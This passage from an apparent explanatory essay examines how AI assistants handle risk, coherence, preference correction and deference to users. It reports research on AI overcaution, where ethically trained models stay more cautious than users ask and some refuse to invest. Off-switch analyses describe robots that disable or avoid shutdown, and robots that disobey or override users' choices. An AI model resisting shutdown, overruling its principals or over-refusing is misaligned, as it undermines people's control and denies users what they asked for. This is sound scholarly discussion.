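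Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models' choices largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, but that the goals behind those choices were sometimes, in Andrews's summary, "unappealing". In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar repeated the forced choices with systematic variations and concluded that earlier claims of coherence may have been overstated. They too found less incoherence in models that had time to reason. If a model has a bad goal, greater coherence won't help the user, because the model will pursue that goal more reliably.

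### Betting against a forecaster

The most detailed measurements concern probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, showed fifteen models the last 60 daily returns of a share and asked about the next day's. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of each combination of two or three ranges, putting each of the 14 questions in a separate conversation. One model gave 0.40 for a small fall, 0.38 for a small rise, and 0.82 for one or the other, which should have been 0.78, the sum of the first two.

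The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). This doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, because there were only fifteen models and they differ in many other ways.

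There is, however, a mathematical reason to expect some improvement. Andrews and Sarkar cite earlier work by Paleka and colleagues showing that incoherent forecasts can always be corrected so that they do better on average across the events, whatever happens. For example, correcting probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error from 0.41 (0.4² + 0.5²) to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it stays dry. The gain is certain but very small, and the correction doesn't help a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent but badly wrong.

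Preferences offer no equivalent guarantee, because no event will show that a user was wrong to prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff.

In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a comment that the user was feeling optimistic. Most of these remarks made the forecasts less coherent, increasing the guaranteed profit about tenfold in some cases. Naming the company or adding a news headline also made the forecasts less coherent, although either might help a forecaster. The incoherence almost vanished when they put all 14 questions in one prompt.

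### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the way language models produce text makes them incoherent. Goldstein claims that a model's choices can't in general be coherent, whether it always picks the most probable next word or draws one at random, even if the underlying probabilities are as good as they could be.

Suppose a model is unsure which ranking of the three cities is right, and its probabilities are 40% for Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam and 20% for each of three others:

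- Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff
- Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok
- Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff

If someone asks the model to choose between Cardiff and Bangkok, it gives Cardiff a probability of 60%, because two of the rankings, with weights of 40% and 20%, put Cardiff higher. The same calculation gives Bangkok 60% against Amsterdam, and Amsterdam 60% against Cardiff. A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore chooses in a circle, as a majority of raters can even when each rater is consistent. A model that draws its answers at random can give contradictory answers with as few as two rankings.

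Goldstein's example for beliefs involves two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model is 40% confident that their chances are 30% and 40%, 30% confident that they are 10% and 20%, and 30% confident that they are 20% and 10%. When asked about A and B separately, it gives the most likely answer, 30% for A and 40% for B. When asked about "A or B", it answers 30%, because the last two hypotheses both imply 30% and it is 60% confident that one of them is right. On bets that pay $100, it would pay $70 for separate bets on A and B and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it loses $40 for certain. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses to get 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which add up correctly.

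In this example, giving the most likely answer can make the model incoherent only if no single hypothesis has more than half the probability. Goldstein expects such uncertainty to be common, since a model trained to predict varied text must spread its probabilities. However, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts at 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so it usually put most of its probability on one answer. Its forecasts were still slightly incoherent, which suggests a different cause from Goldstein's, namely that its answers to related questions didn't reflect a single view of the share price.

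The argument also doesn't establish how large the losses will be. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, the forecasts in Goldstein's example guarantee a bettor about 0.13 per unit staked, more than sixty times the average for GPT-OSS-120B. All fifteen models they tested generate text from next-word probabilities, yet the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between them. A limit that applies equally to all of them can't explain that difference, and it still allows a developer to reduce the losses substantially.

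Goldstein accepts that a model might avoid the problem within one continuous conversation. If it has already put A at 30% and B at 40%, a capable model can see those answers and reply that "A or B" has a probability of 70%. This fits the finding that incoherence nearly disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions together. But each conversation may then have its own coherent set of beliefs and preferences, depending on what the model happened to say first. A user who discusses her pension on Monday and her savings on Thursday could get conflicting answers, even if each conversation is coherent. Keeping a record of the first conversation would help, but it would also preserve any mistake the model made there.

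### Training for good conduct makes models cautious

Even a perfectly stable attitude to risk may come from training unrelated to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models in five ways. In one task, a model had $10 and could invest any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing what it invested and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times that amount. Each dollar invested gains about 15 cents on average. Some models invested everything, and others nothing or almost nothing. Each model behaved much the same across tasks and sums of money, so most of the variation was between models.

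Models with higher ratings for safety or ethics tended to be more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether one caused the other by training several models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour and comparing their choices before and after. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk-taking by 2% to 8%. Some of the models trained on all three qualities refused to invest at all.

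The models stayed cautious even when the prompt told them to take more risk. Wang and colleagues did change instruction-tuned models' answers to a risk questionnaire considerably by asking them to be bold or cautious. But an ethically trained assistant may still be less bold than its user asks it to be.

The effect carried over to forecasting. When Ouyang and colleagues had models predict companies' investment from earnings call transcripts, light or moderate ethical training sometimes made the predictions more accurate. Heavier training made the models underestimate what the companies planned to spend. Honesty doesn't require low forecasts, so this looks like a side effect rather than something the training was meant to teach.

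Reasoning pushed Tak and colleagues' models towards the highest average payoff, while ethical training pushed them towards safety. Neither change depended on what any one user wanted.

### What coherence buys the user

Suppose a user would put $4 of the $10 into the risky investment herself. An assistant that always invests the full $10 has stable preferences and passes every test of the axioms, but it invests $6 more than she wants. Another assistant invests $3 or $5 depending on how she words the request. Its choices are inconsistent, but they are always within $1 of what she wants, so it serves her better on this task.

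That could change if someone else controls the wording. A fund that earns a fee on every trade could phrase its offers so that the second assistant keeps moving her money back and forth, paying the fee each time. The first assistant would invest the $10 once and then refuse to trade. Coherence protects the user most when an assistant deals repeatedly with people who profit from its mistakes.

Consistency also makes an assistant easier to check. Ajayi and colleagues observe that an agent is easier to trust if its actions in one situation help predict its actions in another. If the assistant always invests the full $10, the user can discover the problem in a single trial and ask for something safer. If its answers depend on stray remarks about her phone battery, a good result today is weaker evidence of what it will do tomorrow.

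Andrews suggests working out which probabilities and utility functions would explain the choices of models that pass the tests. A user who satisfies the axioms could compare those utilities with her own. The investor has none to compare, so she would have to decide which of her two choices she stands by before she could judge whether a coherent assistant is serving her.

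## Should an assistant correct preferences before acting on them?

When a user's choices conflict, as the investor's do, some designers would have the assistant resolve the conflict for her by working out a corrected version of her preferences and acting on that.

Suppose a user takes $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but then takes a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Together these choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory, and changing either one would make them consistent. If the assistant changes the first, she loses a guaranteed $3,000, and if it changes the second, she gives up a chance of $4,000 for a slightly better chance of $3,000. Since both changes satisfy the axioms, the assistant needs some other reason to choose between them.

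### What she would want if she knew more

The simplest correction is to act on the user's informed preferences. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for choosing. An assistant following this definition starts with what the user chose and believed, replaces her false beliefs with true ones, corrects her reasoning and predicts what she would then choose. The prediction is easy in the case of the investor who misread a 3% pension contribution as 30%.

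The user with the two gambles has no false beliefs to correct, because she knows every prize and probability. The assistant could explain that her choices conflict, but when experimenters did this, some people changed their choices, others dropped the axiom, and many did neither. So her informed preferences may be the same as her current ones.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition. He imagined someone who picks box A because she thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in a sense she wants B. His proposal extends this idea from one false belief to a person's whole outlook, and from one person to everybody. A future superintelligent AI would use what it knows about all living people to predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be.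 It would then act on the wishes that largely agreed, and hold back where the predictions conflicted or were too uncertain.

We can apply this to one user by having the assistant predict what many improved versions of her would choose. Suppose half of them keep the certain $3,000 and change the other choice, a third change the first choice and keep the other, and the rest keep both. Because they disagree, the assistant should not act. But she has asked it to choose a gamble for her, and doing nothing would forfeit the prize.

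### A utility function assembled from parts

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that behaviour alone can't reveal what an irrational person wants, set out a research agenda in 2019 for constructing a utility function from pieces of a person's thinking. Its main steps are:

1. Collect her partial preferences, which are comparisons she makes between imagined situations that differ in only a few ways. Some come from asking her brief hypothetical questions.
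2. Give each one a weight for how strongly she holds it, and put the weights on a common scale.
3. Adjust the weights using her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be less swayed by fear.
4. Combine everything into one utility function, using default rules wherever her own views don't settle the matter.

Suppose the user's preference for the certain $3,000 has a weight of 3 and her preference for the 20% chance of $4,000 has a weight of 2. An expected-utility function can fit only one of these preferences, so the assistant keeps the first. If she also says that she doesn't want to be swayed by certainty for its own sake, and the assistant responds by halving the first weight to 1.5, it keeps the second instead.

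Unlike the first two proposals, this one always produces an answer, and it uses her own opinion of her choices. However, nothing she said implies that the weight should fall by half. If it fell by a quarter, to 2.25, the first preference would remain. Armstrong didn't claim that his method would find a uniquely correct utility function, only that it could find an adequate one. That may be enough to avoid disasters, but it gives her little reason to accept a particular correction when a different default would have reversed it.

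### Axioms built into the questions

An assistant can also prevent inconsistencies rather than correct them later. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish empirical alignment, which fits an AI to observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which fits it to axioms that people have agreed in advance. They favour prescriptive alignment because they think people are fairly good at defining rational rules but bad at following them. In their view, someone whose choices form a cycle has usually lost track of her options, so an assistant that copies those choices only reproduces her confusion.

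One recommended procedure comes from Jansen and colleagues (2022). The assistant asks the user to compare two options. After each answer, it adds every ranking that follows by transitivity and skips those pairs in later questions. It continues until every pair is ranked. The final ranking is always transitive, whatever the user answers. The procedure also saves the user time. Ten options make 45 pairs, but an assistant that chooses its questions well needs to ask about no more than 25 of them.

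The holidaymaker prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If the assistant asks her about only two of these pairs and infers the third by assuming her preferences are transitive, it will get the third wrong and miss the cycle.

| Questions the assistant asks | What it infers | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiff or Bangkok, then Bangkok or Amsterdam | Cardiff beats Amsterdam | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
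| Bangkok or Amsterdam, then Amsterdam or Cardiff | Bangkok beats Cardiff | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff |
| Amsterdam or Cardiff, then Cardiff or Bangkok | Amsterdam beats Bangkok | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |

Any of the three cities can rank first, depending on which question the assistant skips. In each case, the assistant infers the opposite of what the user would have answered, and neither of them finds out.

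The procedure enforces transitivity but not independence, though a designer could extend it to enforce both. If the assistant first asked the user with the two gambles about the certain $3,000, it would infer that she also wants the 25% chance of $3,000. If it first asked about the two unlikely prizes, it would infer that she also prefers the gamble to the certain $3,000. Rodemann and colleagues justify building in axioms on the grounds that they are widely accepted. The experiments in which people chose rules for themselves support this justification better for transitivity than for independence.

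A designer could try to keep whichever preference is stronger, since Rodemann and colleagues point out that the same procedures can gather information about intensity. Suppose she would still take the sure money if it fell by $100, and would still try for the $4,000 if the rival prize rose by $100. Those two amounts aren't directly comparable, because she would receive the first for certain and the second only a quarter of the time. Multiplying the second by 25% would put them on one scale, but expected utility theory treats probabilities that way, and she doesn't.

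Rodemann and colleagues also tested text generation. They compared two ways of picking words from the same language model. One scored better on a measure of resemblance to human writing, and the other on a measure of coherence and variety. Human judges found the second method's text more coherent 66% of the time. This is evidence against imitating people too closely. But the test still ultimately relied on what people preferred when they saw the results, and it didn't involve any of the rationality axioms.

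### Is the idealised self still her?

Philosophers criticised idealised preferences long before anyone tried to build them into AI. David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed person could compare the lives open to her only if she knew what living each one was like. But one experience can change how the next one feels, so her verdict might depend on the order in which she had them. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person's character affects what she can appreciate, and no single character could appreciate every life she might lead. The idealised self might also be a poor judge of the actual one. Sobel suggested that the idealised self could see her actual self's life as an ordinary person would see life after a severe brain injury, and think her actual self would be better off dead.

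Peter Railton had already avoided part of this problem by asking what the idealised self would want her actual self to want, given her situation. An expert climber might love a dangerous route but not want it for a beginner. This helps only if the idealised self cares about the actual one, which information alone doesn't guarantee. A more modest reply is to idealise less. To correct a user's misreading of a pension form, the assistant needs one fact, not the experience of every possible retirement.

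David Enoch asked in 2005 why we should idealise people's preferences. We read a watch in good light because there is a fact about what time it is, and good light helps us see it. But if what is good for someone depends on what she wants, there is no independent fact that improved wants would help her see. Sobel replied that people want things for what they are actually like. The investor rejected a 30% contribution that nobody had offered her, so her informed preference is a better response to the real offer. This is a good reason to correct her preference, but it doesn't apply to the user with the two gambles, who already sees both options as they are.

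All these arguments assume that people have stable preferences to idealise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences have several layers, change over time and partly form while being measured. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. An assistant that asks a user hypothetical questions about who she wants to be may therefore create the deeper preference it then claims to have found.

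Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, so that people endorse any changes on reflection. They also say that some layers of preference are fairly steady, including abstract values such as security and achievement. A defender of idealisation can argue that these values could guide an assistant in decisions about a career or a house purchase. But both of the user's choices between gambles are compatible with valuing security, so these values don't determine which choice to change.

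### A proxy or a tool

An assistant could consider only how much risk to take for its user, without trying to find her ideal preferences. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, compares two models. In the first, the assistant is a proxy that represents its user, so it should copy her risk attitude as closely as possible. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool meant to get good results. The developer sets the tool's risk attitude or keeps it within narrow limits, and users can choose among several tools.

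Which model is better depends partly on why the user's risk attitude matters to her. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser bets her retirement savings without telling her, and wins. If caution is only her way of getting money, she has lost nothing she values. This view allows an assistant to take risks she wouldn't, if that serves her goals better. But if she cares about not having her savings put at risk, the bet was bad for her however it turned out, which favours a proxy.

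A proxy for the user with the two gambles wouldn't need to repair anything. In Buchak's theory, a function r converts the probability of doing better into a weight. If her utility equals the dollars, r(p) = p/(2 − p) fits both of her choices:

- The 80% chance gets a weight of 0.667, so the gamble is worth about 2,667 and she takes the certain $3,000.
- The 25% and 20% chances get weights of 0.143 and 0.111, so the prizes are worth about 429 and 444, and she tries for the $4,000.

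Squaring the probabilities explained the choice of L1 and L4, but it can't explain her choices here. It makes the weight on the $4,000 exactly 0.64 times the weight on the $3,000 in both decisions, so she would choose the same prize both times. Many other functions do fit, but they give different rankings of gambles she hasn't faced, so the proxy needs more evidence about her. The proxy would also violate independence, which leaves her open to the coin-toss money pump unless it can commit to a plan.

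Clatterbuck and colleagues use the menu of funds in a workplace pension as a model for tools. The brokerage Charles Schwab illustrated three portfolios by showing how each would have performed from 1970 to 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | What $10,000 became | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

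An investor can choose from this table without having a utility function, and the table omits extremes such as an all-stock portfolio. Limits like this are the main attraction of tools, since a perfect proxy for someone who hates being late might drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. But if every tool on offer maximises some expected utility of money, each will conflict with at least one of the user's two choices about her gambles. The axioms don't determine which choice she should give up, but she can pick the tool whose conflict she minds less.

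A developer could also choose an intermediate design. The assistant could copy its user's attitude except where it is reckless, or start with a default attitude and move part of the way towards hers. It could also use a different fixed attitude for each kind of task, such as being more cautious about savings than about restaurant bookings.

### Finding out how much risk she wants

Both models need some information about the user, and the usual ways of getting it are unreliable. In a 2002 experiment, the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people ten choices between a safer gamble that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was 10% in the first choice and rose by ten percentage points each time. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safer gamble four times and then switches. Depending on the condition,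 56% to 81% of participants switched later, which shows they were risk-averse.

Holt and Laury found that people chose more cautiously between gambles when real money was at stake than when the choices were hypothetical. People also became more cautious as the real stakes rose, which their hypothetical choices did not predict. Other methods of measuring caution give different results and even rank people differently. So a quiz about imaginary gambles may give an assistant a precise number that fails to predict what its user wants when her own money is at stake.

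Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in simply asking the user how willing she is to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, answers to a general question like this predicted behaviour in experiments with real payoffs. A single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk across areas such as driving, health and money. Attitudes still vary a lot between areas, so Clatterbuck and colleagues would use the answer only to place the user in one of five broad classes. A travel assistant might get someone who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and someone who answers 9 or 10 there one hour before. The assistant would then adjust to the user's behaviour when she travels, but wouldn't apply what it learned to her investments.

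They haven't tested this scheme on users. It doesn't necessarily conflict with Ellis and Huang's finding that a person's earlier choices guided Claude better than her own description of what she wanted. Ellis and Huang used choices between gambles to predict other choices between gambles, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that such choices predict other kinds of decisions. Neither approach would fit the user with the two gambles if it gave her a single score for caution.

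An assistant that knows little about its user needs a default attitude to risk, and Buchak proposes the most cautious one that is still reasonable. For example, a driver with broken rear seat belts should ask his passengers before setting off, but he doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late. A designer could extend this rule to users whose choices conflict, so that the assistant keeps the user's choice of a certain $3,000 but replaces the 20% chance of $4,000 with the 25% chance of $3,000.

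Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts exposing people to losses as worse than denying them gains. A client whose adviser is too timid has also lost a better chance of a comfortable retirement. Treating her loss as less serious assumes a cautious view of risk, which she may not share.

### One choice for a thousand people

An assistant's developer makes this decision for many users. In her 2022 chapter *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma argues that a choice which is reasonable for one person can look wrong when one system makes it many times. Her main example is an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would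 choose the first, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral.

Suppose a designer must set one policy for a hundred such rescues, whose outcomes are independent. The safe policy saves 100 people. The risky one saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. To the designer, the safe policy seems far too cautious. Thoma concludes that an artificial agent may need to be cautious if it stands in for an individual user, but should be risk-neutral if it stands in for the designers or regulators who control many agents.

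This argument is weaker when the risky option is only slightly better on average. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves an average of 1.02 people, compared with one for the certain rescue. Over a hundred rescues, the risky policy would save fewer people than the safe one about 46% of the time. It would take more than 30,000 rescues to bring that chance below 0.5%. The argument also requires the outcomes to be independent. Repeating a risky investment policy across a million users doesn't make it safe if one market crash hits them all.

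The argument also seems weaker when the risk falls only on the user. Suppose 1,000 people face the user's choice between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. If the assistant gambles for all of them, they win about $3,200 each on average, and the chance that their total falls below the guaranteed $3 million is less than one in 10,000. But about 200 of them get nothing, and the other 800 don't share their winnings. Thoma accepts that a cautious individual wouldn't endorse the risk-neutral policy. In the rescue case, someone who doesn't know which accident she might be in has a better chance of survival if the centre takes the risk, so she has a reason to accept it. The user with $3,000 on offer has no such reason unless everyone agrees to pool the money.

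### Who answers for a bad outcome

Suppose the assistant changes the user's first choice, gambles and wins nothing. She can fairly say that this wasn't her decision. Clatterbuck and colleagues adopt the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that AI systems usually act together with people, and that those who supervise them bear much of the responsibility. Nyholm compares this to a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun and an adult gives the orders. On this view, a user who has to monitor her assistant and can stop it may be responsible for what it does. If the developer does the monitoring, the developer should bear more of the responsibility.

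A user's approval isn't enough if she has no time to consider what she is approving. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a test driver behind the wheel. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that investigators thought would probably have prevented the crash, and the car alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors charged only the driver, although investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't shift the blame to users by asking them to approve a plan at the last second. An assistant that rewrites its user's preferences and shows her an "accept" button just before the market closes would shift the blame in much the same way.

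They think developers have a duty to test how assistants with different risk attitudes perform, publish the results and exclude reckless settings. If a user then picks an assistant whose record she can understand, she takes on some responsibility for its risks.

Thoma doubts that designers and users can always share responsibility fairly. If a designer makes rescue centres cautious because individual coordinators would be, it seems unfair to blame the designer when more people die overall. If the designer makes them neutral about risk, it seems unfair to blame a coordinator whose centre saved nobody when it could have saved someone for certain. Whoever is held responsible for a decision has a claim to have it framed from their own point of view, but when the two points of view recommend different actions, both claims cannot be met.

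### How people correct one another

Designers will decide which preferences count as errors, and experiments suggest that people let their own ideals affect that judgement. In *Projective Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2019), some participants decided which payment plans others could choose from. These participants often removed plans that paid more at the earlier date but less in total, although they could have offered advice instead, and they believed they were helping.

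Ambuehl and colleagues compared three explanations. Participants might have been neutrally trying to correct other people's mistakes. They might have been protecting others from mistakes they made themselves, in which case those who chose impatiently against their own better judgement should have imposed the most patience. Or they might have been imposing their own ideals, in which case the patient participants should have imposed the most patience. The third explanation fitted best. Telling participants about others' choices and mistakes changed how strict the restrictions were, but patient people still imposed more patience.

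A further test examined whether participants were acting on their ideals or correcting present bias. When both payments lay in the future, immediate money tempted nobody, so someone who only wanted to correct present bias should have intervened less. Participants intervened slightly more often, even though they correctly predicted that others would be more patient. The pattern extended to real policies, with lighter drinkers more supportive of higher alcohol taxes. So a patient developer might program an assistant to override the present-biased user on day 30 and sincerely believe that the assistant was fixing her mistake.

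Björn Bartling and co-authors found more restraint in experiments with about 14,000 Americans. Participants could intervene when a misunderstanding of the options was about to lead someone to choose against their own preferences. A large majority were willing to provide the missing information, but only a minority would take away the person's freedom to choose. This held whether or not the person was to blame for the misunderstanding.

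The two results are compatible. In Bartling's experiments, the mistake was factual and information could correct it. Ambuehl's participants could disagree with the choosers about how much patience was good for them, and they intervened far less when the experimenters removed this disagreement by setting the choosers' goal. An assistant that corrects a user's misreading of a form is therefore likely to have public support, but one that removes the impatient option may only be enforcing its designer's tastes.

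### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that AI can help people without taking options away. In 2024 he described "choice engines", systems that recommend products or plans while correcting for missing information and for biases such as neglect of the future. Suppose a buyer wants the car that will cost her the least over six years. One model is $1,500 cheaper than another but uses $500 more fuel each year, so over six years it costs her $1,500 more. A choice engine would recommend the other model but still let her buy the first. Because it can adapt to each person, it is less clumsy than a tax or a ban that treats everyone alike.

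Sunstein has long judged such interventions by whether they make people better off in their own view. Sugden objects that this standard is unclear when a person has no settled judgement. The investor, for example, keeps whichever pension rate is the default, so she may approve of whichever one the engine picks. Sunstein accepts that the standard can allow more than one answer in cases like this, and that designers may then have to ask directly what makes people's lives go better. But a patient designer and an impatient one would probably answer differently.

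Unlike the car buyer, the user with the two gambles isn't overlooking a cost. A choice engine could show her the two decisions side by side, but if it recommended changing one of them, it would be relying on its designer's view of risk.

Sunstein also warns that self-interested companies could use the same technology to exploit people's biases. If the function fitted to the user's choices is right, she would sell an 80% chance of $4,000 for any certain sum above about $2,667. An engine designed to help her would use this estimate to turn down gambles she would regret, but a dealer's engine could use it to offer her $2,700 for this gamble, which is worth $3,200 on average, and she would accept.

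## When should an assistant defer to a user it thinks mistaken?

An assistant can tell its user what it plans to do and let her decide, rather than correct her preferences in advance. Suppose the investor has turned down a 3% pension contribution, and the assistant suspects that she misread it as 30%. It could enrol her anyway, leave things as they are, or defer to her, which means proposing to enrol her and then doing whatever she says.

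### Her answer as evidence

Researchers model this situation as an assistance game. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) defines this as a game in which the human and the AI receive the same payoff, but the AI is uncertain about the human's preferences. The AI can therefore treat the human's decisions as evidence of what it should try to achieve.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a simple version of this question, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. A robot that is certain of its goal may have a reason to disable the switch, because it can't achieve that goal while off. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because a rational human would press it only if the plan was bad for her.

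To see what deferring is worth, suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the investor misread the form. If she did, enrolling her is worth +10 to her. If she read it correctly and can't spare the money, enrolling her is worth −10. Leaving things as they are is worth 0. The expected value of enrolling her without asking is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

If she always answers correctly when asked, the expected value of deferring is

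0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The assistant gains 1 by deferring because the user stops the plan in the one case in ten where it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational user is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks the plan could either help or harm her. Deferring is still strictly better when the assistant is very confident, but the gain is smaller.

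But the investor may already have misread the form once. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. She then approves a good plan 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−10) = 7

The assistant now does better by enrolling her without asking. More generally, if she errs with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 10e, which is more than 8 only if e is below 10%, the assistant's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant that would otherwise act should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, if it is 99% sure it is right, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

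A larger possible loss strengthens the case for asking. Suppose enrolling her by mistake would leave her unable to pay her rent, an outcome worth −50.

| Value if the plan is wrong for her | Act without asking | Defer to a user who never errs | Defer to a user who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| −50 | 4 | 9 | 6.2 |

With the larger loss, the assistant should defer to anyone who errs less than about 36% of the time.

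### How rational is she?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference depends on the human's competence. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also analyse a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, using the noisy-choice model. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

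Gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess, and S is how steeply, on average, her chance of approving a plan rises with its value. If her answers don't depend on the plan's value, S is zero and deferring can't help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

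A designer who makes the assistant very unsure of what its user wants, in order to raise σ² and secure deference, also makes it worse at telling which plans are worth proposing. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a simulated robot more uncertain than the evidence justified, it produced less value for the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Even a perfectly rational user may lack information that the assistant has. Suppose a user refuses to contribute to her pension because she doesn't know that her employer will match her contributions, but the assistant does. Her refusal shows what she wants given what she knows, which may differ from what she would want if she knew about the matching. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an AI with private information sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when it is helping a perfectly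 rational human. The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the user what it knows. Communication never reduces their expected payoff, but limited communication can make the AI defer less.

### Learning from orders

An assistant can use a person's earlier orders to judge whether her latest one is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on that estimate. In the paper's simulations, a person who sometimes made mistakes ordered one of ten actions in each round. The actions differed in ten features, and she cared about some features more than others.

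If the inferring robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of her orders, it never does worse on average than the obedient one. It does better unless the person is perfectly rational, because it can sometimes recognise an order as a mistake. As it learns more about her, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The robot eventually gains more from disobeying a person who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what she wants.

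The advantage can disappear if the model is wrong. When the robot's model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always followed orders. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient but still did better than one that always followed orders. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots models with more features than they seem to need. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

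The user with the two gambles shows what can happen when a feature is missing. She takes a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose an assistant sees her make each choice equally often and fits the noisy-choice model to them, with a utility for each sum of money. Whatever those utilities are, the gap in expected utility between the two options is four times as large in the first decision as in the second. In the model, errors are more likely when the gap is small, so it fits best if her second choice is the error. The fitted model predicts that she will choose the chance of $4,000 in the second decision only 39% of the time, although she always does. An assistant that acts on this estimate will overrule her there every time. If she values certainty for its own sake, the assistant is mistaking a settled preference for an error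 because the model has no feature for certainty.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If the answer is often no, the robot's model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. But it wouldn't help this user, because each of her choices fits some utility function on its own. To notice the problem, the assistant would have to examine her orders together, as economists do when they test a record of purchases.

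### Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that designers can't rely on uncertainty to make an AI defer. In one of his examples, which develops a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI assistant called Rob is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks and Alice always answers correctly, she approves 90% of the time and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

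That small gain disappears if Alice's answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or fooling herself about what she wants. Designers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but then it would lack the good understanding of people that many tasks require.

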